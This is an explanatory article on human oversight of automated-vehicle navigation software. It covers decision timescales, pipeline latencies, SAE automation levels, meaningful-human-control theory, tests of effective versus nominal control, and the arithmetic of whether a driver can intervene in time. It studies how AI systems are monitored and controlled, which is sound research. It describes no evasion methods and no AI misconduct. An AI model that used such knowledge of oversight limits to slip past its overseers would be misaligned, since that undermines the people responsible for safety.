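# Human oversight of AI vehicle-navigation systems: monitoring, intervention and effective control

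## What a navigation system decides and who can oversee it

The navigation system of an automated vehicle is the software that locates the vehicle, interprets its surroundings, chooses its route and manoeuvres, and controls its steering, braking and acceleration. This is broader than the everyday meaning, which is usually a screen that gives directions. Human oversight of such a system means that a person can watch what the software does and correct it. That person may be a driver behind the wheel, a passenger, a worker at a remote desk or someone at the company that runs the fleet. Each can oversee only some of the system's decisions, largely because the decisions differ so much in how long they take.

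### The decisions on one drive

In a hypothetical ten-minute trip across town to a railway station, the system picks the ring road over the city centre before the car moves. Halfway along, a parked van blocks the lane, and the system moves the car into the next lane when a gap opens. Near the station, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars and the system brakes hard. Between these events, it corrects the steering and speed many times a second, and nobody on board would think of those corrections as decisions.

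In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided the driving task into three levels, and engineers still use the division. The strategic level covers where to go, when, and by which route. The tactical level covers lane changes, turns and overtaking. The operational level covers direct control of the vehicle through steering and pedals. *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020) puts the timescale of strategic decisions at minutes to hours, tactical ones at seconds, and operational ones at hundreds of milliseconds. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022), a study of touchscreen use while driving, gives similar timescales for drivers' own strategic and tactical decisions.

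The choice of the ring road is therefore a strategic decision, and the lane change is a tactical one. The emergency braking involves two levels, because stopping for the pedestrian is a manoeuvre and applying the right brake force is vehicle control, but both must happen within the shortest of the three timescales.

### How the system reaches a decision

Conventional driving software splits the work into stages. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025) compares Autoware and Apollo, two freely available driving programs, and finds the same four main modules in both: localisation, perception, planning and control. Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe the same sequence, but call the perception stage "scene understanding" and add a fifth layer for interaction with the people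 in and around the vehicle.

Localisation establishes where the vehicle is, to within a few centimetres, and which way it is facing. Satellite positioning gives a rough location, which narrows the search to one part of a detailed digital map. The software then matches data from cameras, motion sensors and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) against that part of the map.

Scene understanding detects other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, places them on the map and predicts where they will move next. On the trip to the station, this stage has to detect the pedestrian and predict that they are about to enter the road.

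Path planning takes the route as given and computes the next stretch of trajectory, with a speed for each part of it. It uses the traffic rules, the state of the signals and the predicted movements of everyone nearby, and it includes the choice to pass the parked van. Some of this planning can be quite simple. *VAP* (2024) describes how Autoware uses a state machine, a module that switches the vehicle between a few fixed modes, for example from driving to stopping when the software detects a pedestrian close by.

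Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and keeps correcting the difference between planned and actual motion. According to *VAP*, control needs the least computing of all the modules and is the most vulnerable to errors.

A decision cycle is one pass from sensor input to a decision. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) timed these passes on a full-scale automated vehicle running Autoware. The average pass took 522 milliseconds: preparing the sensor data took 91, localisation 31, perception 281 and planning 119. One pass in twenty took more than 789 milliseconds, and the slowest took 1.4 seconds. At 64 km/h, a car covers about nine metres during an average pass. The real delay is longer because the measurement excludes the capture of the sensor data and the response of the brakes and steering.

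About 370 of the 522 milliseconds were overhead, spent moving data between programs on the vehicle, and the paper estimates that a faster transfer method would save some 232 milliseconds per pass. The figure describes one vehicle and one version of the software, and other set-ups are much quicker. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) timed the path from the LiDAR sensors to the module that estimates collisions, using a benchmark that simulates Autoware. New data arrived ten times a second, which sets an implicit deadline of 100 milliseconds. Every scheduling method tested met it, and the best stayed under 25 milliseconds even in the worst case. A simulated workload that ends at the collision estimate is a weaker guide to a car on the road than measurements from a real vehicle, but it does show how fast the software has to run.

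How long a pass takes is separate from how often the system makes decisions. The LiDAR on the real vehicle also delivered ten scans a second, so new data arrived well before the software had finished processing the old. Control can run even faster, because it can keep correcting the vehicle's motion between perception results.

Newer "end-to-end" systems merge the stages. A trained network turns sensor data into a trajectory or driving commands, and developers train the whole chain together instead of building each module separately. *Beyond Planning* (2026) also brings control inside the trained system. In this design, perception takes about 16 milliseconds per cycle, and a "fast path" that updates the commands between perception results takes less than half a millisecond. Nearly all the configurations in the paper fit within the 50 milliseconds available at 20 cycles a second. At that rate,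 the ten-minute trip to the station contains 12,000 cycles.

The same paper tested what happens when perception slows down. With the fast path running, the driving score hardly changed. When the same network instead held its last command until the next perception result, driving collapsed at five results a second, so a fifth of a second was too long for that network to go without a new command.

Merging the stages can also make it harder to work out afterwards what went wrong. An engineer investigating why a modular system braked can look up which objects it had detected and what paths it had predicted for them. An end-to-end network may not produce these records unless its developers build them in.

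### Who can oversee the system at each level of automation

The engineering body SAE International publishes the standard six-level scale for describing how driving is divided between person and software. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, defines the levels by the role of the human user, the driving automation system and the vehicle's other systems. The equivalent ISO text, available as iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, limits the scale to tactical and operational driving, which excludes decisions about whether to travel, where to go and which route to take.

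The table adds the people who can oversee the system at each level. It uses Fernández Llorca and Gómez's terms for the people in the vehicle: driver, backup driver and passenger.

| SAE level | What the system does while engaged | Who can oversee it |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Driver, who does all the driving |
| 1: Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver |
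| 2: Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | Drives within its design limits and requests a takeover when it cannot continue | Backup driver |
| 4: High driving automation | Drives within its design limits and brings itself to a safe state when it cannot continue | Passenger, remote worker, fleet operator |
| 5: Full driving automation | As Level 4, without design limits | Passenger, remote worker, fleet operator |

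Engineers call the "design limits" the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. A system at Level 3 or above is called an automated driving system (ADS) because it performs the whole driving task inside that domain. The safe state at Levels 4 and 5 is the minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition. Fernández Llorca and Gómez doubt that Level 5 is a useful category, since any real system will have some limits.

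Automation levels apply to individual features, and only while those features are engaged. One car can offer Level 2 assistance on the motorway and Level 4 parking at the destination, so the same person supervises the driving for most of the trip and has no driving duties while the car parks. Automatic emergency braking on its own does not count as driving automation, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. In a vehicle with an ADS, crash avoidance is one of the system's functions. The hard stop near the station could therefore come from a safety aid that backs up a driver or from the software doing the driving, and the person in the front seat would have quite different duties in the two cases.

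J3016 calls the backup driver at Level 3 the "fallback-ready user". This person does not have to supervise the system all the time, but must respond when it requests a takeover or when something in the vehicle obviously fails. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must not rely on anyone to respond. Designers can let a person take over driving at these levels, or prevent it if they judge that it would raise the risk of a crash.

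Passengers still control the trip. Fernández Llorca and Gómez write that passengers can choose the destination, change the route and ask to stop as soon as possible. They also suggest that passengers could influence some tactical choices, for example by asking the vehicle not to overtake or to wait longer at a junction, but in 2021 they found no settled way of doing this.

Other overseers work outside the vehicle. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reported that the 2021 revision of J3016 added terms for remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a worker gives the vehicle information or advice while the system keeps driving. In remote driving, the worker steers, brakes or accelerates over a network. A fleet operator has broader powers, and may well choose a robotaxi's route. Its functions, according to the version of the standard at iTeh Standards,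 include checking that vehicles are ready, putting them into service, authorising trips and their routes, handling emergencies, calling in remote assistance and taking vehicles out of service.

Official texts disagree on who counts as a user, according to the comparison in Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles*. J3016 has separate roles for driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, dispatcher and assistant, and a person can hold only one at a time. China's standard also counts the dispatcher as a user, whereas the United Nations framework applies its term "ADS user" to occupants, drivers, fallback users and passengers.

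### In the loop, on the loop, in command

European policy has another vocabulary for oversight, which applies to AI of every kind. It comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group defined three approaches:

- **Human in the loop** is the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".
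- **Human on the loop** is the capability for human intervention during the system's design cycle, together with monitoring of its operation.
- **Human in command** is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical impact, and to decide when and how to use it. That includes deciding not to use it in a particular situation.

The caveat about the first approach clearly applies to a vehicle that may run 20 cycles a second, though how far depends on the decision and on human reaction times.

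Fernández Llorca and Gómez matched loop terms to the SAE levels: the driver at Levels 1 and 2 is in the loop, the backup driver at Level 3 is on the loop, and the passenger at Levels 4 and 5 is out of the loop. They took their definitions from research on human-machine interaction, not from the expert group, so the match is easy to misread. A system with a human in the loop performs some tasks and then waits for a human command before it continues. With a human on the loop, the system works independently while a person monitors it and can step in if it fails. With the human out of the loop, the system makes every decision. The expert group had no out-of-the-loop category, and the mapping does not include a human in command.

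Some of the matches are loose even by the study's own definitions. A Level 2 system keeps steering without waiting for a command before each correction, until the driver overrides it or it switches off, which sounds more like a human on the loop. At Level 3, "monitoring" overstates the backup driver's duty, since the driver may in theory turn to other tasks, although Fernández Llorca and Gómez think that in practice the driver has to pay attention almost all the time.

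"Out of the loop" describes the passenger's part in steering and manoeuvres but not in choosing the destination, and it leaves out everyone who is not on board. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* gives a more careful description, with shared control at Levels 1 and 2, supervised autonomy at Level 3, and distant human monitoring "at most" at Levels 4 and 5. A fleet operator who decides when and where driverless cars run comes close to the expert group's human in command, even if nobody at the company could have braked for the pedestrian. Fernández Llorca and Gómez even count the pedestrian as a human on the loop, since stepping into the road forces the vehicle to change its path. That stretches the term a long way, because the pedestrian can affect one decision but cannot supervise the system.

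A person can be assigned any of these roles and still be unable to do the job. J3016 assigns roles according to the system's design, not the person's performance, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on "still has the role of driver". Such a driver has nominal control, which exists on paper but which the person cannot use in time or well enough to change the outcome. A person has effective control if they can notice and understand a failure and have the time, means and authority to correct it.

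## What separates effective control from nominal control

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes how people end up with nominal control. The system decides so fast, and draws on so much information, that human controllers lose track of their role and can no longer direct it, although they remain technically "in the loop" or legally liable. Several groups of researchers have tried to say what these controllers lack, some to work out when it is fair to hold a human responsible for what a machine does, and others to work out when a supervisor actually reduces the risk.

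### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Critics of those weapons wanted a human to stay in or on the loop. But *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that a human's involvement guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed the phrase "meaningful human control" into a theory. They built on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this idea from a single mind to a combination of people and machines, and sets two conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

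Tracking means that the system's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons, as the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. This must hold in situations that have not yet come up as well as in those that have. One illustration is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

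Suppose a car's software learned to recognise pedestrians mainly from images of people on marked crossings. It might brake correctly at every crossing in town but fail to react when someone steps out between parked cars. The reason to brake is the same in both places, so a car that brakes only at crossings is not responding to that reason, even if its record is good.

The definition requires the reasons to be human but leaves open whether they are a driver's, a designer's or a legislator's. For driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the system to follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's own interpretation of them. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) gives the example of a driver who wants to change lanes smoothly. The car tracks that reason if it changes lanes in a way the driver considers smooth. Reasons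 can conflict. A car that speeds because its passenger is late for a train tracks the passenger's reason but not the legislator's. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that a system can perfectly track the reasons closest to the action and still fail to track more distant ones.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The name comes from the way philosophers treat drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. If someone had secretly drugged the driver, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

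A hypothetical driver-assistance system has cameras that sometimes miss stationary vehicles in low sun. The engineers know this but assume that dealing with it is the driver's job. The drivers accept that they are responsible but think the cameras detect everything. Neither group both understands the weakness and accepts responsibility for handling it, so nobody meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this gap between programmers and military commanders, and it applies to cars with little change. They also think that a rule making the driver responsible is not enough. Designers of assisted cruise control need evidence that drivers are able and motivated to supervise it, and drivers may need new training and licences.

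Both conditions apply to a whole arrangement of people, machines and roads. A city could improve tracking without touching the software, for example by giving automated vehicles their own lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. The conditions can hold even when nobody could have intervened at the critical moment, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require the controller to be close to the event in time or space. The theory is therefore useful for judging a transport system, but it does not settle whether a particular driver could have prevented a particular crash.

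### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are also hard to translate into a design. According to *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, the concept still gives too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to provide that guidance through four properties that designers can work on. They developed the properties by brainstorming across engineering, philosophy and design, so these are proposals rather than experimental findings.

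One feature of effective control is a "moral operational design domain", which covers where a system ought to work as well as where it can. For example, a robotaxi might be able to pass a school at the full speed limit at closing time, but its operator might decide that it should not.

Under effective control, people and software also have compatible representations of the task, of each other's limits and of who is doing what. Without this, a driver may believe the car is steering when the software has left the steering to the driver.

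Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want a person's responsibility to match their authority and ability. They take the rule from earlier work on human-machine systems, and it amounts to a simple ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to do, and have authority only over what they are able to do. Ability includes skill, tools and time. A driver can have final authority over a car but lose the ability to exercise it through inattention or lack of practice. A car that alerts the driver only at the last second has the same effect. In both cases, the driver keeps the authority and responsibility but loses the ability to act. Of the four properties, this match between responsibility, authority and ability comes closest to the difference between nominal and effective control.

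The remaining property is an explicit link between the system's actions and the people whose decisions led to them. Those people should know at the time that they are responsible. Investigators should also be able to trace an outcome back to those decisions, so companies have to log their choices about design, use and policy.

### What an individual overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From that purpose they derive four conditions, all of which a person must meet to be an effective overseer.

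Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer has none, and neither does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex still has self-control, but a severely sleep-deprived one may not. Overseers also need fitting intentions, which means that they want to reduce the risk and give other people's interests reasonable weight.

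Causal power and epistemic access largely overlap with the Delft group's ability and authority. Self-control is the more important addition. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Even if this overseer has a working stop button, knows the vehicles well and sincerely wants to prevent a crash, the oversight still fails. Replacing the worker would not help much, because the job's design causes the failure.

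Overseers' intentions can go wrong for similarly ordinary reasons. A remote worker whose bonus depends on keeping vehicles moving has a motive not to intervene in a doubtful manoeuvre. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after every override may stop overriding when they doubt that they could justify it.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. A driver who cannot help losing attention after an hour of uneventful supervision lacks self-control in this sense, and is therefore not morally responsible for missing a hazard at that moment. Tracing the lapse to an earlier choice, such as picking up a phone or drinking before driving, can restore some of the driver's responsibility. If the driver's attention drifted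 without such a choice, responsibility may lie with whoever designed the task. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their definition as a blueprint for legal responsibility.

Some experimental evidence supports linking control to responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These self-reports are weak evidence of how well either group could have prevented the crash.

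A person's formal position is a poor guide to whether their control is effective. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the loop terms much as human-machine research does, calling a person in the loop a "gate" and a person on the loop a "switch". In their vehicle example, the driver is a gate when the car waits for confirmation before changing lanes, and a switch when it reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects. A driver who confirms every lane change without looking adds no safety, and an attentive driver with only a switch may well do better, even though a gate sounds like the stronger form of control. Baum and Laux count someone as an overseer only if that person is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor and intervene.

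Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this measure, any harm that overseers cause by overriding a system that was right counts against them. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

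### Green's criticism and the case for testing

All these accounts allow that a person could meet the conditions for effective control. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that many people do. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on the oversight of algorithms, such as those that produce the risk scores judges see before sentencing, and found little evidence to support the policies. People tend to defer to automated advice, even after training and explicit instructions to check it. When they do override it, they often make the decision worse. Explanations of the algorithm's output do not reliably help, and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were.

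Green argues that rules requiring human oversight cause harm when that oversight is only nominal, because they lead the public to believe that a human will catch a flawed system's mistakes and they shift blame from the people who built and bought the system to the person using it. After faulty facial recognition led police in Detroit to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators had become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", meaning people who are blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

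Green's evidence comes mostly from courts, police forces and welfare agencies. Drivers have less time to act than a judge, who can spend an hour on a risk score when a driver may have two seconds. But drivers can see some errors as they happen, such as a car leaving its lane, whereas a judge cannot check a prediction about what a defendant will do next year. The evidence is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests, since Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many algorithmic errors.

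The argument about blame applies more easily to cars. A manufacturer can advertise how well its car drives itself and, after a crash, point out that the driver was supposed to be supervising.

Green would still allow human oversight, but would presume that it does not work until the agency shows that it does, through experiments on lay people and then on practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) considers what such proof could look like for the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 requires effective oversight of high-risk systems.

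A checklist is the cheaper way to assess whether human oversight is effective. An auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, knows about the tendency to overtrust AI and has a stop button. A company could meet all these requirements and still employ an overseer who misses the system's errors. Experiments cost more but test this directly. Overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect its errors, intervene when necessary and correctly choose which decisions to override. This takes specialists and often several studies, and the results may not carry over to another setting. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the tests, for example after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding experiments where its results are unclear.

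Langer and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they explain how to test oversight but don't show that any overseer would pass. Their approach suits vehicles better than many other uses of AI. They worry that some goals, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. It is much easier to establish whether a car hit a barrier, and a simulator can stage the same failure for a hundred drivers without injuring anyone. Testing can therefore supply the evidence Green complains is missing, though the results may support Green's pessimism.

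### A test of five questions

Together, these accounts give a working test for a driver, a remote worker or a fleet supervisor. The test must be applied to a particular kind of failure, because the same driver may have effective control when the system takes a wrong turning but none when it misses a pedestrian. Control is effective only if the answer to all five questions is yes.

| Question | What to measure |
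|---|---|
| Can the person notice the failure? | Share of staged failures detected without a prompt, time from the first visible sign to detection, and number of false alarms |
| Can they understand it? | Answers when the tester pauses the simulation and asks what the system is doing and what will happen next, and share of correct choices between braking, steering and leaving it alone |
| Can they act in time? | Time from the first visible sign to a completed correction, compared with the time before harm becomes unavoidable |
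| Can they act with authority? | Whether their command overrides the system every time, whether they need permission, and what happened to people who intervened before |
| Can they do all this under the real workload? | The same measurements over a full trip or shift, with the usual side tasks and number of vehicles, and with failures as rare as the test can make them |

Noticing a problem and understanding it are both parts of epistemic access, but they need separate questions because they have different remedies. A driver may know from an alarm that something is wrong without knowing what it is. Time and authority are both parts of causal power, and a person can just as easily have one without the other. The question about workload mainly covers self-control, but it also tests intentions, since bonuses, quotas and reports affect people on the job but not in a laboratory.

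The steps share one time budget:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act + vehicle response ≤ time available

The time available to respond runs from the first visible sign of the failure to the last moment when a correction could still prevent the harm. An average response time within that limit is not enough, because many of the slower people will still be too late. Misses also accumulate across the steps of a response. A driver who notices 90% of failures, understands 90% of those and corrects in time 90% of the ones they understand will prevent harm in only about 73% of cases.

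None of these accounts sets a threshold for effective control. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Evaluators also need to check a good score against Gaube and colleagues' standard by comparing the harm with and without the overseer. The test covers only the person's control, so tracking is still needed to assess whether the system serves the right reasons, and tracing to establish who is responsible for it.

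### A driver told to supervise a car that fails without warning

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that can normally complete a whole trip on its own. The manufacturer emphasises this ability in its marketing, but the driver must supervise constantly. The driver does not have to hold the wheel, and the car does not check whether the driver is paying attention. The car alerts the driver with a message and a loud sound when it needs help.

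Suppose that, forty minutes into a quiet journey, the software fails to detect a motorcyclist in the next lane and the car begins to move across without any message or sound. It will hit the motorcyclist in two seconds. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes similar silent failures staged in a driving simulator.

The driver has authority. Turning the wheel or braking overrides the system at once, and nobody has to give permission.

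It is much less certain that the driver will notice in time. The motorcyclist is in plain view, but nothing directs the driver's eyes to that side of the car, and an instruction to stay alert cannot keep them there. A driver who spends the first second and a half looking at the dashboard has half a second left. The arrangement fails on this question because it depends on the driver happening to look the right way.

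The driver also lacks the understanding needed for effective control, unless a display shows what the car has detected. The manoeuvre begins like every safe lane change before it, so a driver who sees the motorcyclist still has to work out whether the car has detected the motorcyclist too and is about to correct itself. Waiting a moment to find out is reasonable, but it uses up the time available to intervene.

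Even an attentive driver may be too slow. If it takes 0.8 seconds to notice the movement, 0.7 to realise that the car will not correct itself, 0.4 to turn the wheel and 0.3 for the car to respond, the total is 2.2 seconds, but there were only two seconds in which to avoid hitting the motorcyclist. These figures are illustrative, and a real test would measure them for many drivers.

The workload makes each of these steps harder. Someone who expects trouble during a ten-minute simulator test might do well. The driver in the example has gone forty minutes without a problem, in a car whose advertising suggests there will not be one, and nothing in the car checks whether they are still watching. On these assumptions, the driver passes the question about authority but fails the other four, so the control is nominal. A checklist could easily miss this, because the wheel and brakes work and the manual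 instructs drivers to supervise.

An alarm would help with failures that the software can detect early enough, but this car gave no warning because its software had not detected the motorcyclist. To sound an alarm, the car would need a separate sensor or program to catch what the main system misses, and a car with a reliable one could probably brake without waiting for the driver.

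## Whether a person can and should intervene in every decision cycle

The European expert group says that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, softens the second claim to not "necessarily desirable", which suits driving better. Whether a person can intervene can mostly be calculated, but whether they should depends on the decision and on how well the software drives without intervention.

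### How many cycles pass before a person can act

A person's response time is the sum of the steps from noticing a problem to acting on it. Remote workers also have to wait for the picture to reach them and for their command to reach the vehicle. Dividing the total by the cycle time gives the number of cycles that pass before the person can change anything:

cycles passed = (noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + latency) ÷ cycle time

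Suppose a car is on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and its software completes a decision cycle every 0.1 seconds. Suppose also that an alert driver needs one second to respond and that the brakes then slow the car at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The software completes 36,000 cycles an hour, and the car moves 3 metres in each. In the second the driver takes to respond, the software completes 10 cycles and the car travels 30 metres. Braking takes another 30² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres, so the car stops after about 94 metres.

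If a stationary lorry comes into view 80 metres ahead, software that brakes one cycle later stops the car after 67 metres. By the time a driver brakes, only 50 metres are left, and the car hits the lorry at about 51 km/h. A delay of one cycle is optimistic for the software, since the full-scale vehicle running Autoware took 522 milliseconds for an average pass. With that delay, the car would need all 80 metres to stop.

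One second is optimistic for the driver too. It is realistic for someone already watching the road, but people taking over from an automated system usually need longer. If the driver took 2.5 seconds to respond, the system would complete 25 cycles and the vehicle would travel 75 metres before the brakes came on. If a remote worker responded in one second, over a connection that added an assumed 0.3 seconds, the figures would be 13 cycles and 39 metres.

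At a city speed of 14 m/s (50 km/h), the car moves 1.4 metres per cycle. The one-second response still spans 10 cycles, but the car travels only 14 metres in that time and another 14 while braking. The number of cycles is therefore a poor measure of danger, because whether the car stops in time depends on distance. The cycle count measures how many decisions the software makes without the person.

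Route decisions leave a person much more time to intervene. If the software reviews the route once a minute, and a passenger needs 15 seconds to notice that the car is heading for a closed bridge and choose another way, only a quarter of a cycle passes. The car covers 210 metres in that time, so the passenger may miss the next turning, but the usual result is a detour.

| Decision | Assumed cycle | Assumed response | Cycles passed | Distance covered before the person acts |
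|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking at 30 m/s | 0.1 s | 1 s | 10 | 30 m |
| Braking at 14 m/s | 0.1 s | 1 s | 10 | 14 m |
| Lane change at 30 m/s | 5 s | 2 s | 0.4 | 60 m |
| Route change at 14 m/s | 60 s | 15 s | 0.25 | 210 m |

Nobody can intervene in every steering and braking cycle. If approving each command took one second, a driver would need ten hours to approve the commands from one hour on the motorway. The car would also have to hold each command for a second while it waited for approval. In the *Beyond Planning* experiments, one network's driving collapsed when it held its commands for a fifth of a second.

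Most cycles make only a small correction to the one before, and an error that lasts one or two cycles often ends before it has moved the car noticeably. A person can help with errors that last longer. At ten cycles a second, a car that drifts towards the kerb for three seconds does so over 30 cycles, and a driver who misses the first 15 may still have time to turn the wheel.

### Gates and switches

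All these calculations assume that the car keeps going while the person is thinking. Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch depends on whether it does. Their test is whether the process can still produce a decision without the person. If it cannot, the person is in the loop, and their part is "constitutive". If the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them, the person is on the loop, and their part is "corrective".

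On one step of an older scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. On the next step, it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this changes the kind of role a person has, although it is only one more increment on the scale. If the driver falls asleep, for example, a car that needs approval to change lanes stays in its lane, but a car that only allows a veto changes lanes anyway.

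A veto is only useful if the time allowed is longer than the person's response time. A driver who needs two seconds to respond can stop a lane change that the car announces three seconds ahead, but not one it announces one second ahead.

With a gate, the gap in traffic may close while the driver is considering a lane change, so the software has to check the gap again after the driver agrees. In practice, the driver approves the intention to change lanes, and the software decides when and how to do it. This is probably the only way a gate can work at motorway speed, since it lets the driver decide slowly while the software keeps running ten cycles a second.

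In Baum and Laux's example, the driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing, but neither for an emergency stop, which happens too fast to correct in real time. Baum and Laux add that a driver is a gate for the destination if the system cannot set or change it without them.

By this test, the driver of a Level 2 car is on the loop, because the car keeps steering unless the driver intervenes. Fernández Llorca and Gómez placed the same driver in the loop, drawing partly on a looser description in which the operator is permanently connected to a system that can handle only some tasks. That description fits Level 2, but it covers how closely the driver is supposed to follow the driving, not what the car does if the driver stops following it.

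Many Level 2 cars check the driver's attention by requiring them to touch the wheel or look at the road every so often, and eventually turn off the assistance if they don't. The driver is therefore a gate for keeping the assistance on, but still a switch for each steering command between checks. At Level 1, a driver using adaptive cruise control is a gate for steering, because the car does not steer itself, and a switch for speed.

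A Level 2 car acts in every decision cycle, whether or not the driver is watching. If the driver looks away for two seconds at 30 m/s, the car travels 60 metres and completes 20 cycles. Describing the driver as "in the loop" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the car waits for the driver.

A driver who watches closely but never has to intervene makes no causal difference to where the car goes. Baum and Laux still count this watching as a large part of effective oversight, because the driver would have corrected a bad decision. But the records of an uneventful trip look the same whether or not the driver was attentive, and the difference shows only in a real or staged failure.

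### Limits set in advance

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop oversight into three kinds according to when the person acts. In synchronous oversight, the person watches the system and can change a decision before it takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, they review what the system did, perhaps in daily logs or a weekly audit, and change its future behavior. In anticipatory oversight, they set the limits within which the system may decide.

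Only synchronous oversight can protect a pedestrian who is in front of the car now. The other two kinds can take place later, so they can cover decisions made too quickly for a driver to check. Nobody in the car will notice if the software loses track of a cyclist for a single cycle, but an engineer who finds the same lapse a thousand times in the fleet's logs can work on fixing it.

Baum and Laux illustrate anticipatory oversight with emergency braking. A person may be able to adjust the system's sensitivity or the distance at which it reacts, perhaps within limits set by law. Through these settings, the person influences every emergency stop without taking part in any particular one.

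A speed limit for the vehicle works in the same way. If a fleet operator caps its cars at 8 m/s (29 km/h) on streets near schools, a car with a one-second response and the same brakes as before needs less than 13 metres to stop, compared with 28 at 14 m/s. The operator makes the decision once, in advance, and it applies to every cycle on those streets. The limit also helps anyone who has to intervene, because the car travels less far while they respond.

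Baum and Laux count a design choice as oversight only if the limit it sets applies to a system in operation and to the particular setting where it runs, and people can revise that limit after seeing how the system behaves. If nobody can revisit the choice during the system's life, they call it design. The expert group's concept of human on the loop is broader on this point, because it includes intervention during the design cycle.

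Setting limits requires foresight instead of quick reactions, which is a weakness on public roads. An operator can cap speeds near schools because everyone knows that children run into the road, but cannot set a limit for an unforeseen hazard. Limits also involve trade-offs. Brakes that react to weaker signs of danger will stop the car for more pedestrians, but also for more shadows and plastic bags, which risks a rear-end collision when traffic is close behind.

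People who set limits or review logs can also be more independent than the driver. Baum and Laux warn that someone who both operates and oversees a process is prone to conflicts of interest and to trusting the machine too much. Where a driver must do both, they suggest that someone else review the overall pattern of decisions.

### Whether intervention makes driving safer

The case for letting people intervene is simple for destinations and routes. People know where they want to go, they usually have time to say so, and a mistake rarely delays them by more than a few minutes. It is harder to judge whether they should intervene in steering and braking, because overriding the software can cause a crash as well as prevent one.

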